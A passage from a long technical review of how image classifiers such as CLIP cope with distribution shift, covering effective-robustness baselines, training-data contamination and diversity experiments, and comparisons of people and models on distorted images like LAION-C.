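Radford and colleagues next fitted a simple classifier to CLIP's image embeddings, using ImageNet's labelled training set. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy on the shifted sets fell slightly. Only ImageNetV2, the set most like ImageNet, showed a clear improvement. Accuracy fell on four of the others, by 1.9 points on ImageNet-A, 2.8 on the sketches, 3.8 on ObjectNet and 4.7 on ImageNet-R.

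Even on ImageNetV2, where CLIP's accuracy rose from 70.1% to 75.9%, its effective robustness fell from about 6 points to roughly zero, because the line fitted earlier gives a baseline of about 76% for a model with 85.4% on ImageNet. The loss was gradual, and a classifier fitted with 16 labelled examples per class was already less robust than zero-shot CLIP, although the two matched on ImageNet. Radford and colleagues could not confidently explain the loss.

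Later results are less discouraging. Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP*, fine-tuned CLIP models with several designs and training sets. Effective robustness fell in each case, but for almost all the training sets it stayed well above that of models trained only on ImageNet. *Improving Robustness of Foundation Models in Domain Adaptation with Soup-Adapters* (2025) describes an earlier remedy by Wortsman and colleagues: averaging the network's weights from before and after fine-tuning. This keeps much of fine-tuning's gain on ImageNet and loses less performance on shifted images.

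### The choice of the original test set

The baseline judges every model against its ImageNet score, but CLIP's training images came from elsewhere. Suppose an ImageNet model and a web-trained model both classify half of a third set of photographs correctly. The ImageNet model will tend to score higher on ImageNet, and the web-trained model higher on held-out web photographs. The web-trained model has therefore done better than its ImageNet score would predict, but using web photographs as the baseline would favor the ImageNet model instead.

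Shi, Carlini and colleagues found this reversal in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023). They compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on 15 million captioned photographs from YFCC, a collection of Flickr images. On ImageNetV2, the YFCC models looked more robust when the baseline used ImageNet accuracy, but the ImageNet models mostly looked more robust when it used accuracy on a YFCC test set.

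They proposed a baseline that uses both accuracies, x and y:

logit β(x, y) = w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b.

This replaces the line with a plane. Shi and colleagues fitted it to ImageNet models, CLIP models and models trained on mixtures of the two kinds of data. They left out ImageNet-A because of its bent line. Average effective robustness on the other four sets then almost vanished:

| CLIP models | Baseline from ImageNet alone | Baseline from both test sets |
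|---|---|---|
| Trained on YFCC | 2.59 points | 0.77 points |
| Trained on LAION | 5.96 points | 0.00 points |
| Downloaded LAION models, not used in the fit | 22.59 points | 1.30 points |

The first two rows are weaker evidence than they appear. The plane was fitted to those same models, and the second accuracy largely indicates which dataset a model was trained on, so the plane could account for most of the difference between the groups. The downloaded models are better evidence because the plane predicted their accuracy but was not fitted to them. They still kept an advantage of 7.5 points on ImageNet-R.

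Crabbé and colleagues reply that CLIP models are clearly more robust to shifts away from ImageNet, and that dividing shifted accuracy by ImageNet accuracy gives similar results. But this ratio also treats ImageNet as the starting point, so it doesn't answer the objection.

The two baselines suit different questions. A developer choosing a classifier for drawings cares that the web-trained model classifies more of them correctly, which is true whichever baseline is used. The baseline does matter when asking whether web training teaches a model to cope with unfamiliar pictures. Shi and colleagues' results suggest that CLIP's accuracy under distribution shift is mostly what one would expect from its accuracy on pictures like those it trained on. They acknowledge that their method requires knowledge of each model's training data, which rules out many leading models, and that drawings may not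 be unfamiliar to a web-trained model.

### Models of 2025 and 2026

*IronViT* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested several current image encoders under one protocol. The table also includes the older models from Radford and colleagues' results.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoisyStudent | 88.3% | 80.2% | 74.7% | 84.9% | 47.6% |
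| CLIP, zero-shot | 76.2% | 70.1% | 88.9% | 77.2% | 60.2% |
| CLIP, fitted to ImageNet | 85.4% | 75.9% | 84.2% | 75.3% | 57.4% |
| SigLIP2 | 83.8% | 77.8% | 95.8% | 85.6% | 76.0% |
| PE-Core-L | 83.6% | 77.9% | 95.3% | 90.2% | 73.5% |
| IronViT-Softmax | 83.3% | 76.9% | 94.1% | 82.0% | 71.2% |

The newer encoders beat CLIP on every set, and the best two beat it by at least 13 points on the sketches. But they still lose about 6 points on ImageNetV2, as CLIP did in 2021. By the line fitted earlier, an ordinary model with their ImageNet accuracy would lose about 10, so their effective robustness is only 4 to 5 points. On this rough estimate, CLIP's successors have mostly moved along the line, with no sign that they have moved further above it.

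PE-Core-L belongs to a family that Meta trained on 5.4 billion captioned images. *Perception Encoder* (2025), which introduced it, reports that changes to the training method often helped more on shifted images than on ImageNet. A final stage of training at higher resolution raised ImageNet accuracy by 0.5 points and the average over six test sets by 1.4, with no increase in computation. Heavier cropping, flipping and recolouring of the training images raised accuracy on ObjectNet by 2.4 points. Training method as well as data therefore affects these scores. But the six-set average includes ImageNet-A, where accuracy rises steeply with ImageNet accuracy even for ordinary models, so some of the extra gain may just reflect that relationship.

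The tests differ in how well they still separate models. On ImageNet-R, all five image encoders that Huang and colleagues tested zero-shot scored between 93.5% and 95.8%, leaving little room for improvement. Scores still vary widely on ImageNet-A and the sketches, but the best model differs, with PE-Core-L leading on ImageNet-A and SigLIP2 on the sketches. On ObjectNet, versions of Meta's encoder in development scored about 87%, compared with 72.3% for CLIP. The current encoders rank in almost the same order on ImageNetV2 as on ImageNet, so ImageNetV2 is of little use for choosing between them. However, they all still score lower on it than on ImageNet, which the five people tested by Shankar and colleagues did not.

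Faulty labels also make further accuracy gains harder to interpret. *When does dough become a bagel?* examined the remaining errors of top models on ImageNet images with several valid labels, where the best models exceeded 97% accuracy. Nearly half of the supposed mistakes were acceptable answers, but human reviewers found about 40% obviously wrong.

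## Experiments separating size, diversity and familiarity

Web-trained models do better on new photographs and drawings than their ImageNet scores predict, and Shi and colleagues traced most of that advantage to the models' training data. But web collections are larger and more varied than ImageNet, and also more similar to the tests. Comparing released models can't separate the effects of these differences, so researchers have trained many smaller models, changing one thing at a time.

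### More images from the same source

The simplest way to test the effect of size is to discard training images at random, which shrinks the dataset without changing its mix of images. Taori and colleagues trained networks on 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32 of ImageNet. Each cut lowered accuracy, but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (accuracy beyond what the ImageNet score predicts) stayed the same.

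Suppose a smaller training set lowers a network's ImageNet accuracy from 76% to 50%. Its ImageNetV2 accuracy would fall from about 64% to about 38%, according to the line fitted earlier. The network would do much worse on both tests, but the gap between them would still be about 12 points.

When Miller and colleagues plotted their CIFAR-10 networks' accuracy on shifted test sets against accuracy on the original test set, the networks also fell on one line, even those trained on a random 1% of the images. The same linear relationship held for satellite photographs, computer-rendered objects and artificial fog.

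Adding more kinds of object didn't help either. Taori and colleagues trained networks on 500, 250 or 125 of ImageNet's classes and tested them all on the 125 classes they had in common. Again, accuracy changed but effective robustness did not. They warn that these experiments never used more than ImageNet's 1.2 million images. Extra images might start to improve robustness once accuracy on the original test is close to its maximum.

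Adding images from a different source sometimes improves robustness, evidently depending on what the images contain. Miller and colleagues found that networks trained first on ImageNet and then on CIFAR-10 or satellite photographs stayed on the usual line. On wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, however, networks trained first on ImageNet followed a clearly different line from those that weren't.

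### The same images with different supervision

CLIP differs from an ImageNet classifier in more than its images. Fang and colleagues considered five possible causes of its robustness:

- the number of training images
- the source of those images
- the use of captions in training
- the use of written prompts in testing
- the contrastive loss, which rewards the model for matching each image with its own caption instead of another image's

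They ruled out the first by citing the subsampling results and ran experiments on the others.

To test captions, Fang and colleagues needed images with both a caption and a class label. The 2012 version of ImageNet has no captions, but an earlier release listed web addresses for 14.2 million images, many of them on Flickr, where the photographers' titles, descriptions and tags were still available. Keeping only Flickr images in ImageNet's 1,000 classes left 642,147. They then matched these against the 2012 training set and removed profane text, which left 463,622 captioned images. The text contains the class name for 94% of these images.

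Fang and colleagues trained the same kind of image network on these pictures both as a CLIP model with the captions and as an ordinary classifier with the labels. On most of the shifted test sets, both kinds of model fell on roughly the same line, well below OpenAI's CLIP. The best caption-trained model scored 31.5% on ImageNet and 24.0% on ImageNetV2, where the earlier line predicts about 23%. Starting from OpenAI's finished text encoder raised accuracy but added no effective robustness. Crabbé and colleagues later measured these caption-trained models and also found no effective robustness, which confirms the measurement, though they did not repeat the training.

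This experiment is less informative about drawings because the same model scored only 2.7% on the sketches, which left little room for a difference to show.

Fang and colleagues therefore also tried the reverse, starting with images that do make CLIP more robust and removing most of the language. They first trained a network on the 15 million YFCC photographs with SimCLR, a method that uses no text and teaches a network to match two altered copies of the same image. They then searched the captions for class names and kept the 1.7 million images whose captions mentioned exactly one ImageNet class. These labels were crude and very uneven, with 280,351 images in one class and a single image in another. Even so, the resulting classifier had similar effective robustness to a CLIP model trained on all the images and captions. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets, compared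 with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP.

Prompts and the contrastive loss made little difference. Some of the more than one hundred prompt variations, including ones padded with random words, increased effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy. Mixing a model's answers with random guesses had the same effect. Three contrastive methods that use only images produced little or no effective robustness when trained on ImageNet.

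Fang and colleagues conclude that the training distribution accounts for nearly all of the robustness gains. The evidence is good, although it rests on models of modest accuracy and two sources of images. "Nearly all" may be too strong for drawings and other renditions. On ImageNet-R, Taori and colleagues measured an effective robustness of 22.7 points for an adversarially trained network that had no extra images, and the network was also 5.7 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, found that CLIP models were consistently more robust than ordinary classifiers trained on the same mixtures of image styles.

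### Mixing web sources

In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested whether combining image sources makes a model more robust, using six web sources of 5 to 15 million captioned images each. No single source was best on every test. CLIP models trained on images from Shutterstock, a stock photo company, were the most robust on sketches, while those trained on images from the discussion site Reddit were the most robust on ObjectNet. On ImageNetV2, all six sources produced the same line relating accuracy on that test to accuracy on ImageNet.

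They then combined YFCC with LAION, which is much better for renditions. With 7.5 million images from each, the models' line fell between the lines for the two sources alone. Doubling the mixture to all 30 million images barely moved the line, so effective robustness stayed almost the same. As they varied the proportions, the line moved smoothly from one source's line to the other's. Adding YFCC to LAION therefore diluted the robustness that LAION provided.

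Nguyen and colleagues explain this with a version of the Gaussian model. When noise dominates what a classifier has learned, its accuracy on a test set is

Φ(c√n),

where n is the number of training images, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and c measures how closely the classes in the training data resemble those in the test set. Each test set has its own c. More images raise both accuracies, but the ratio of the two c's, which sets the slope of the line, depends only on the source. Mixing two sources averages their class patterns, so the mixture's slope falls between theirs.

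For example, let sources A and B be equally good for photographs, with c√n equal to 1 for a given number of images. For sketches, let it be 0.4 for A and 0.8 for B. If the noise is the same in both sources, the model gives these accuracies:

| Training data | Photographs | Sketches |
|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | 66% |
| B | 84% | 79% |
| A and B combined | 92% | 80% |
| Twice as many images from B | 92% | 87% |

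Adding A to B slightly improves accuracy on sketches but reduces effective robustness, because a model with 92% on photographs should score 87% on sketches if it learned from B alone. Dilution in this sense doesn't necessarily make a model worse. It means that the same number of extra images from the better source would have helped more. (If A's value for sketches were 0.2 instead of 0.4, adding it would lower accuracy on sketches to 76%.)

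The model also suggests that filtering can help. If an existing classifier is more robust than one trained on the raw data would be, keeping only the images whose labels match its predictions brings the new classifier's slope closer to that of the existing one. LAION's makers similarly used OpenAI's CLIP to discard pairs whose image and caption didn't match well. Nguyen and colleagues say that their theorem only partly justifies this.

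Their experiments used far fewer images than OpenAI's 400 million. But they point out that publicly released CLIP models trained on 15 million images or fewer follow the same robustness trend as OpenAI's. This makes it less likely that size starts to matter only in very large collections, a possibility Taori and colleagues had raised.

### Removing near-copies of the test images

These experiments show that some sources are better than others, but not why. LAION might contain pictures varied enough to teach a model to recognise objects in any style, or it might just contain many pictures like those in the tests.

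A training set has sample contamination if it contains copies or near-copies of particular test images. It has domain contamination if it contains the kind of image that was meant to appear only in the test. For example, if a training set contains thousands of bird drawings but no copy of the test's magpie drawing, it has domain contamination without sample contamination for that image.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, examined the first kind. They found near-copies of 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch's images in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. A LAION-trained CLIP model correctly classified up to 69% of the sketches with a near-copy in the training data, but 35% of those without a similar picture there. That difference may exaggerate the effect of familiarity, since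 common objects are probably easier to recognise and more likely to have a match.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues got stronger evidence by retraining models on filtered data. They started with a version of LAION from which they had removed duplicates, leaving about 200 million images, and added ImageNet's training set. For each test sketch, they used the embeddings of an existing CLIP model to find the most similar ImageNet image, then deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the sketch than that one. The remaining collection was no closer to any test sketch than ImageNet is.

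Deleting the 8.3 million training images closest to the test sketches lowered accuracy on those sketches from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ImageNet-trained model with the same ImageNet accuracy would score only about 14% on them. For ImageNet-R, the same procedure removed 5.7 million images and lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 69.5%. On the other four test sets, deleting the closest images barely changed accuracy.

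Near-copies therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage. Mayilvahanan and colleagues took the rest as evidence that CLIP uses the scale and diversity of its data to learn more general features. But they also noted that the model could still have learned what sketches look like. If the test image was a sketch of a dog, they had deleted similar sketches of dogs but left sketches of other animals and objects.

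They also found that the number of training images mattered little. When they deleted the images least similar to the test sets, a model trained on the remaining 100 million performed about as well as one trained on the full 200 million.

### Removing a whole style

A year later, several of the same researchers removed drawings, paintings and similar pictures altogether. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) calls such pictures renditions and defines them mainly by texture. A picture that keeps fine natural texture counts as natural, even if it is blurry or has a watermark, while one with flat or simplified texture counts as a rendition. Anything in between, such as a tattoo on a clearly visible arm, is ambiguous.

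One researcher labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand, and the team trained classifiers on 13,000 of them to sort the rest into natural images and renditions. They set the classifiers' thresholds so that about 98% of assignments were correct on a separate labelled set. This left most images unassigned but kept sorting errors rare in both groups. LAION-Natural has 57 million images and LAION-Rendition has 16 million.

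By this strict standard, at least 7.9% of the images in the deduplicated LAION collection are renditions, compared with 0.4% in ImageNet. With ordinary thresholds, the shares are 13.9% and 1.2%. Renditions still made up at least 6.4%, or about 12 million images, of the collection from which the 2023 study had removed near-copies. That study had dealt with sample contamination but left most of the domain contamination in place.

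The team then trained CLIP models of the same design on different sets of 57 million images. They also cleaned the test sets by removing images of the wrong kind, such as ordinary photographs in ImageNet-R. The table gives average accuracy on five natural and seven rendition test sets after cleaning.

| Training images, 57 million in each case | Natural tests | Rendition tests |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.7% | 17.8% |
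| LAION-Natural with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| LAION-Natural with 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

A model trained without renditions got fewer than half as many of them right as a model trained on a random sample. The ratio hardly changed as the training sets grew from 4 million to 57 million images, so more photographs didn't make up for the missing styles.

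The random sample also contains many ambiguous images, while LAION-Natural contains none, which weakens the comparison between them. The second row avoids this problem. Replacing 13 million natural images with renditions, without adding ambiguous images, more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on natural images by less than a percentage point. However, the researchers did not control which objects appeared in each collection, so part of the gain could come from a closer match between the objects in the training and test images.

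The result also helps explain Shi and colleagues' finding that CLIP's advantage nearly disappears when the baseline includes accuracy on web images. For the models they trained, ImageNet accuracy alone explained 22% of the variation in accuracy on ImageNet-R. Adding accuracy on held-out LAION images raised this to 98%. The LAION images presumably included renditions too, so accuracy on them would partly have measured how well each model already handled renditions.

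### What carries over to a new style

Some ability does transfer between styles. Mayilvahanan and colleagues added increasing numbers of renditions to fixed sets of natural images. Models trained on more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions. Still, adding a few renditions raised that accuracy more than adding a far larger number of natural images did. Adding renditions also slightly improved accuracy on natural images, though the benefit soon levelled off.

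With the total number of images fixed, a fairly even mixture of natural images and renditions gave the best overall results. The paper's main text puts the best ratio at one to three natural images per rendition, but a figure caption puts it at one to three renditions per natural image. An equal mixture falls within both ranges.

Kempf and colleagues studied transfer in more detail, using smaller datasets whose styles they could control. They combined captioned photographs with up to five other styles from the DomainNet dataset: clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and very simple doodles. In one set of experiments, they tested CLIP models on sketches of certain objects and varied the other images used in training, keeping the total number similar. In the table, "rival objects" are other objects on the list of possible answers, and "unrelated objects" are not on the list.

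| Training images | Accuracy on test sketches |
|---|---|
| Photographs | 19.5% |
| Photographs and sketches of rival objects | 19.2% |
| Photographs and sketches of unrelated objects | 27.1% |
| Photographs and four other styles | 30.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of rival objects | 28.1% |
| The same, but with sketches of unrelated objects instead | 36.9% |
| Photographs, four other styles and sketches of the tested objects | 44.3% |

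The model trained on the four other styles, with no sketches in the added data, gained 10.6 points, about 43% of the difference between training on photographs alone and training on photographs plus sketches of the tested objects. Neither size nor familiarity with sketches can explain this gain, so it is the best evidence that diversity gives a model some general ability.

Surprisingly, adding sketches of rival objects made the models slightly worse. Kempf and colleagues suggest that the models learned a shortcut, treating any sketch as one of the objects they had seen sketched. Sketches of unrelated objects don't encourage this mistake, because those objects are not possible answers. Adding these unrelated sketches to the other styles closed about 70% of the gap. The 2023 experiment was similar in that it removed the closest sketches of each tested object from CLIP's training data but left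 plenty of sketches of other things, and accuracy also held up well.

However, models trained on all the other styles still failed on the doodles. Kempf and colleagues examined the networks and found that doodles shared few internal features with the other styles, which would leave little for the model to reuse. Some styles also helped much more than others, and a few slightly reduced accuracy on the style being tested.

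### Whether the generalisation is an illusion

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* concludes that training on web-scale data "merely creates the illusion of OOD generalization". (OOD, or out-of-distribution, means unlike the training data in some stated respect.) The phrase is a fair description of tests such as ImageNet-Sketch, which was designed to test whether a model trained on photographs could recognise drawings. A model trained on millions of renditions can score well on it without being able to generalise from photographs to drawings.

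The obvious reply is that training data is meant to cover more of the world, including drawings. A developer who needs a model to recognise drawings has no reason to withhold them from training. People also see a great many drawings while growing up, so training a model only on photographs doesn't obviously make its comparison with people fairer. Covering drawings can also be easy, because a model needs few renditions once it has plenty of photographs.

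The reply seems right for styles that are common online, and the high scores are real. But the reply doesn't apply to kinds of image that nobody has collected, and developers can add a missing style only if they know it is missing. A score of 60% on sketches is weak evidence of how a web-trained model would handle a new type of medical scanner or the deliberately unfamiliar distortions of LAION-C.

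*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025), a follow-up study, tests CLIP on data further from its training images. It reports that fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet lowers its accuracy on datasets less like ImageNet, and describes this as consistent with domain contamination. The evidence is weak because fine-tuning could also cause this drop by making the model forget general skills.

The contamination argument has so far been tested mainly on renditions. On ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, which consist mostly of photographs, CLIP models trained on LAION-Natural were as robust as those trained on the full mixture, so that part of CLIP's advantage doesn't depend on drawings. It could come from a general ability, or from web photographs that show objects in the same odd poses and settings as the tests. To find out, researchers would have to remove those photographs and retrain, which is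 harder than removing drawings because it is unclear which photographs count. As Mayilvahanan and colleagues pointed out in 2023, it isn't obvious what kind of image ImageNet-A represents.

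## People and models on distorted images

A model's accuracy on distorted pictures is hard to interpret without knowing how well people do on the same pictures. If a model misidentifies a heavily blurred magpie, the blur may have removed details that people would also need to recognize it. In laboratory tests in 2018, people were far more accurate than image classifiers on most distortions. By 2025, the best classifiers had overtaken people on many of these distortions, partly because they had trained on more images.

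### How a laboratory comparison works

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, designed the experiment that later comparisons adapted. Each trial has three steps:

1. The observer sits in a darkened room at a fixed distance from a calibrated screen, and a picture appears in the centre for 200 milliseconds.
2. A patch of random noise, called a mask, replaces the picture for another 200 milliseconds.
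3. The observer clicks on one of 16 categories, such as dog, car or chair, and guesses if unsure.

The short viewing time makes the comparison fairer to the networks. A standard classifier passes information through its layers once, from pixels to answer. In the brain, later visual areas also send signals back to earlier ones, which probably helps with difficult pictures. People can recognise an ordinary object in less than 200 milliseconds, and the mask interrupts further processing, although it can't rule out feedback completely.

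The 16 everyday categories make the comparison fairer to people, most of whom can't name ImageNet's dog breeds. Researchers group 227 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes into these categories, then add or average the network's probabilities within each one. The choice can change the network's answer. Suppose 100 classes count as "dog" and only one as "knife", and a network gives 0.5% to each dog class and 30% to the knife. Adding the probabilities makes the answer "dog", by 50% to 30%, while averaging them makes it "knife", by 30% to 0.5%. Geirhos and colleagues added them in 2018 but averaged them in later work. Averaging suits the test better because the test shows each category equally often, while the network in this example learned from about 100 times as many dogs as knives.

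### People ahead in 2018

Geirhos and colleagues compared people with three well-known ImageNet networks on twelve kinds of distortion, recording 82,880 human trials. The networks did about as well as people on images with no colour or false colours. People did better on all the other distortions, by a little for low contrast and by more for random noise, blur, rotation and "eidolons", which scramble the picture locally. As the distortions got stronger, the networks also started to favour particular answers, and under heavy noise one of them labelled almost every image a bottle.

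Geirhos and colleagues found that training a network on one kind of image distortion did little to help it with others. Each network beat people by a wide margin on the distortion it was trained on. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, scored close to chance on uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount. The two look much alike to people. Training on a wider range of distortions didn't fix this. Networks trained on all but one of the available distortions scored only 11% to 14% on the kind of noise left out. Guessing would give about 6%, and a network trained on that noise scored over 70%.

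These networks were trained on about a fifth of ImageNet, so the experiment couldn't show whether training on many more ordinary images would help with distortions the networks hadn't seen.

### Larger training sets close most of the gap

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) tested 52 models, some trained on up to 940 million images, on 17 sets of altered pictures. Twelve sets contained images altered by changes such as noise, blur and rotation, mostly at several strengths. The other five contained sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, photographs redone in the style of a painting, and pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture.

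The human data consist of 85,120 trials from 90 observers. Each experiment used four to ten people, but each person judged between 160 and 1,280 pictures after an eyesight test and 320 practice trials. This design measures each observer precisely under controlled conditions, though four people are too few to show how much people differ.

The table shows average accuracy over the 17 sets. The models with 1.3 million training images used only ImageNet.

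| Model | Training images | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.3 million | 55.9% |
| ResNet-50, semi-weakly supervised | 940 million | 67.7% |
| ResNet-101 | 1.3 million | 58.3% |
| ResNet-101, BiT-M variant | 14 million | 67.2% |
| ViT-L, a vision transformer | 1.3 million | 70.6% |
| ViT-L | 14 million | 73.3% |
| CLIP, ViT-B | 400 million | 70.8% |
| NoisyStudent | 300 million | 82.9% |

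The 2023 review *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* reports that two models scored above the human average. These must be the top two, NoisyStudent and the ViT-L trained on 14 million images, so the human average lies between 70.8% and 73.3%. The best models beat people on twelve of the sets. People still did better on blurred pictures, sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings and the pictures with conflicting shape and texture. The review notes that no model came close to people on blur.

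Geirhos and colleagues concluded that larger training sets had the biggest effect on accuracy. The ResNet rows support this, with gains of 9 to 12 points. In a regression over all 52 models, training on more than ImageNet strongly predicted accuracy, while using a transformer instead of an older convolutional design had no significant effect by itself.

The number of training images still leaves a lot of the difference in accuracy unexplained. ViT-L gained less than three points from ten times as many images, and with 14 million images it beat the networks trained on 940 million. A wide ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet scored 67.7% using SimCLR, the method that matches altered copies of the same picture. The ordinary ResNet-50 needed 940 million images to reach that score. SimCLR's advantage seems to come from the blurring, cropping and recolouring it applies during training, because networks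 trained on labelled images with the same alterations did equally well on the distortions. A CLIP model built on a ResNet-50 generalised very poorly to most of the altered pictures, despite CLIP's large training set.

### Attack-trained networks on ordinary distortions

Five of the 52 models were versions of ResNet-50 that differed in how strongly their developers had trained them against adversarial attacks. Geirhos and colleagues found that the stronger this training was, the worse the network coped with random degradations, whereas people resist both small adversarial changes and ordinary distortions. Rotating the pictures by 90 degrees cut accuracy by half.

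Rotating an image changes its pixel values by far more than the perturbation budgets used in adversarial training. Ordinary networks also do badly on rotated images, so adversarial training does not cause the whole drop in accuracy.

Most of this effect is hidden in the average over all 17 sets, which was 54.5% with a budget of zero, 55.1% with the smallest budget, and 50.1% with the largest. Gains on some sets probably offset losses on others. Taori and colleagues, for example, found that adversarial training improved accuracy on the paintings and other renditions in ImageNet-R. The result may also be specific to these networks, which were trained only on ImageNet. The study included none of the later networks that were adversarially trained on a billion web images.

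Still, it shows that a model can have either kind of robustness without the other. CLIP handles many distortions well but fails under adversarial attack, while heavy adversarial training made ResNet-50 more resistant to attacks but worse at handling distortions.

### Distortions that are rare on the web

The 2021 test became weaker as training sets grew, because larger sets were more likely to include the distortions it used. Geirhos and colleagues thought CLIP was unlikely to have trained on many eidolons, but its training data probably included many grey or low-contrast pictures.

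Li and colleagues built LAION-C to reduce this problem. They took 4,368 photographs from ImageNet's validation set, sorted them into 16 categories and applied six artificial distortions at five strengths:

- **Mosaic** replaces each tile of the photograph with a small picture of similar average colour.
- **Glitched** shifts blocks of the photograph sideways, separates the colour channels and adds horizontal lines.
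- **Vertical lines** redraws the photograph as short, bent line segments.
- **Geometric shapes** covers it with 150 to 1,000 squares, circles, stars and other figures.
- **Stickers** covers it with 100 to 1,200 small patches from other photographs.
- **Luminance checkerboard** makes alternate squares of a grid much lighter or darker.

Three kinds of evidence suggest that ImageNet-C's blur and noise are now familiar to web-trained models, while LAION-C's distortions are not. First, LAION-400M contains pictures similar to ImageNet-C's. Second, ImageNet-C is statistically closer to LAION, with an FID distance of about 40, compared with about 70 for LAION-C. Third, recent models' scores cluster near the top on ImageNet-C but vary widely on LAION-C.

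That last comparison is weak evidence of unfamiliarity. Li and colleagues chose distortions on which models did poorly, and they set the strongest level so that either people or a mid-sized vision transformer would perform at chance. Even a familiar distortion can be hard because it destroys information. The search and the FID scores are stronger evidence, although neither can show that a web collection contains no such pictures.

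To check that the pictures were still recognisable, they trained one of the models on 336,000 images with the same distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines, so the pictures still contained plenty of usable information. As in 2018, training a network directly on a distortion made it much more accurate than people.

### Where people lead and where models do

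Nineteen students completed 11,400 trials in total. They had 2.5 seconds to look at each picture and another two seconds to answer, much more time than observers had in the earlier studies. Li and colleagues compared them with 58 vision models, as well as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which were leading multimodal models at the time. EVA-G, a very large vision transformer, had the best overall score. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five strengths. Its "best classifier" column shows the highest score on each distortion among the 16 classifiers with full published results.

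| Distortion | Average person | Best person | EVA-G | Best classifier | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 48.8% | 53.6% | 42.8% |
| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 70.8% | 78.2% | 65.1% |
| Vertical lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 53.6% | 58.2% | 45.4% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 97.2% | 98.6% | 80.1% |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% | 81.0% | 54.2% |
| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% | 53.4% | 36.5% |
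| Average | 47.0% | 55.2% | 67.5% | 70.5% | 54.1% |

People and the best models score similarly on the first three distortions. The best person scores highest on mosaics, and people beat every model on the strongest version of the vertical lines. The models lead overall because of the other three distortions, where they win by wide margins. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet averaged 19.9%, far below people, so models have improved a great deal.

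It's less clear that more data caused the improvement. Five of the other classifiers were CLIP models trained further on ImageNet. The best of the five was first trained on OpenAI's 400 million images and scored 57.8%. The next best had a larger network, was first trained on LAION's 2 billion images, and scored 57.3%. EVA-G was trained on about 30 million images and scored about ten points higher than both.

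EVA-G's training task may explain some of this. The model learned by filling in hidden parts of pictures, which is useful training for recognizing objects behind stickers. (It reproduced a CLIP model's features for the hidden parts, so it also benefited indirectly from CLIP's data.) Four of the 16 classifiers trained this way, and they took the top four places on stickers, scoring from 34.6% to 53.4%. The other twelve scored 24.6% or less. But this success didn't carry over to every kind of covering, as two of the four scored below 12% on geometric shapes, about a third of the average person's score.

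Some of the models' success may also come from the background. Stickers hide about 66% of the object at the weakest level and 92% at the strongest. A model that has learned what usually surrounds a boat could answer correctly from a strip of visible water, without recognising the boat. Li and colleagues think this is likely. People can use the background too, but apparently benefited less from it.

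The published figures for shapes and stickers are also inconsistent. In the main results, the best LAION-trained CLIP model scores 64.4% on shapes and 24.6% on stickers, but its scores in the same paper's breakdown by distortion strength average about 12% on shapes and 45% on stickers. Those averages are close to a different model's scores, so the breakdown may mix up the two models' results. The figures for the other four distortions agree.

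### How fair the comparisons are

Viewing time is the most obvious concern about the 2021 result. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that people might do better with more than 200 milliseconds, so their study compares models with a single human glance. This concern applies much less to LAION-C, because its observers had over twelve times as long and still fell far behind on three distortions. They could also get used to a distortion, since each person saw about 300 pictures with the same one.

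Comparing the best models with the best people raises a different problem, because the top scores are partly due to luck. In LAION-C, each person worked on two distortions, so only about six people attempted each one, and the "best person" in the bottom row combines different people's scores. The "best classifier" column likewise combines several models' scores. Comparing one model with the average person is safer. Averaged over mosaics, glitches and vertical lines, EVA-G scores 57.7% and the average person 55.1%, which is roughly a tie. On the other three distortions, EVA-G leads by 24 to 47 points, which is too much for luck to explain.

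The models had an advantage over people because developers had trained nearly all the classifiers in both studies on ImageNet's labelled photographs, and most of the test pictures came from ImageNet or imitated its classes. LAION-C applied unfamiliar distortions to very familiar kinds of photograph, and the best LAION-trained CLIP model scored 99.8% on the undistorted versions. People in the LAION-C study had 90 practice pictures, half of them distorted in other ways, but they also had a lifetime of experience with objects such as dogs and chairs. It is hard to say whose preparation was more useful, and a test on newly taken photographs would be fairer.

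The choice of distortions matters most, because there is no natural way to average over all possible distortions. The 2021 average weights its 17 sets equally, and three are versions of the eidolon distortion. People would have come out ahead on a test made only of blur, sketches and silhouettes, while models would have looked far superior on one made only of stickers and checkerboards.

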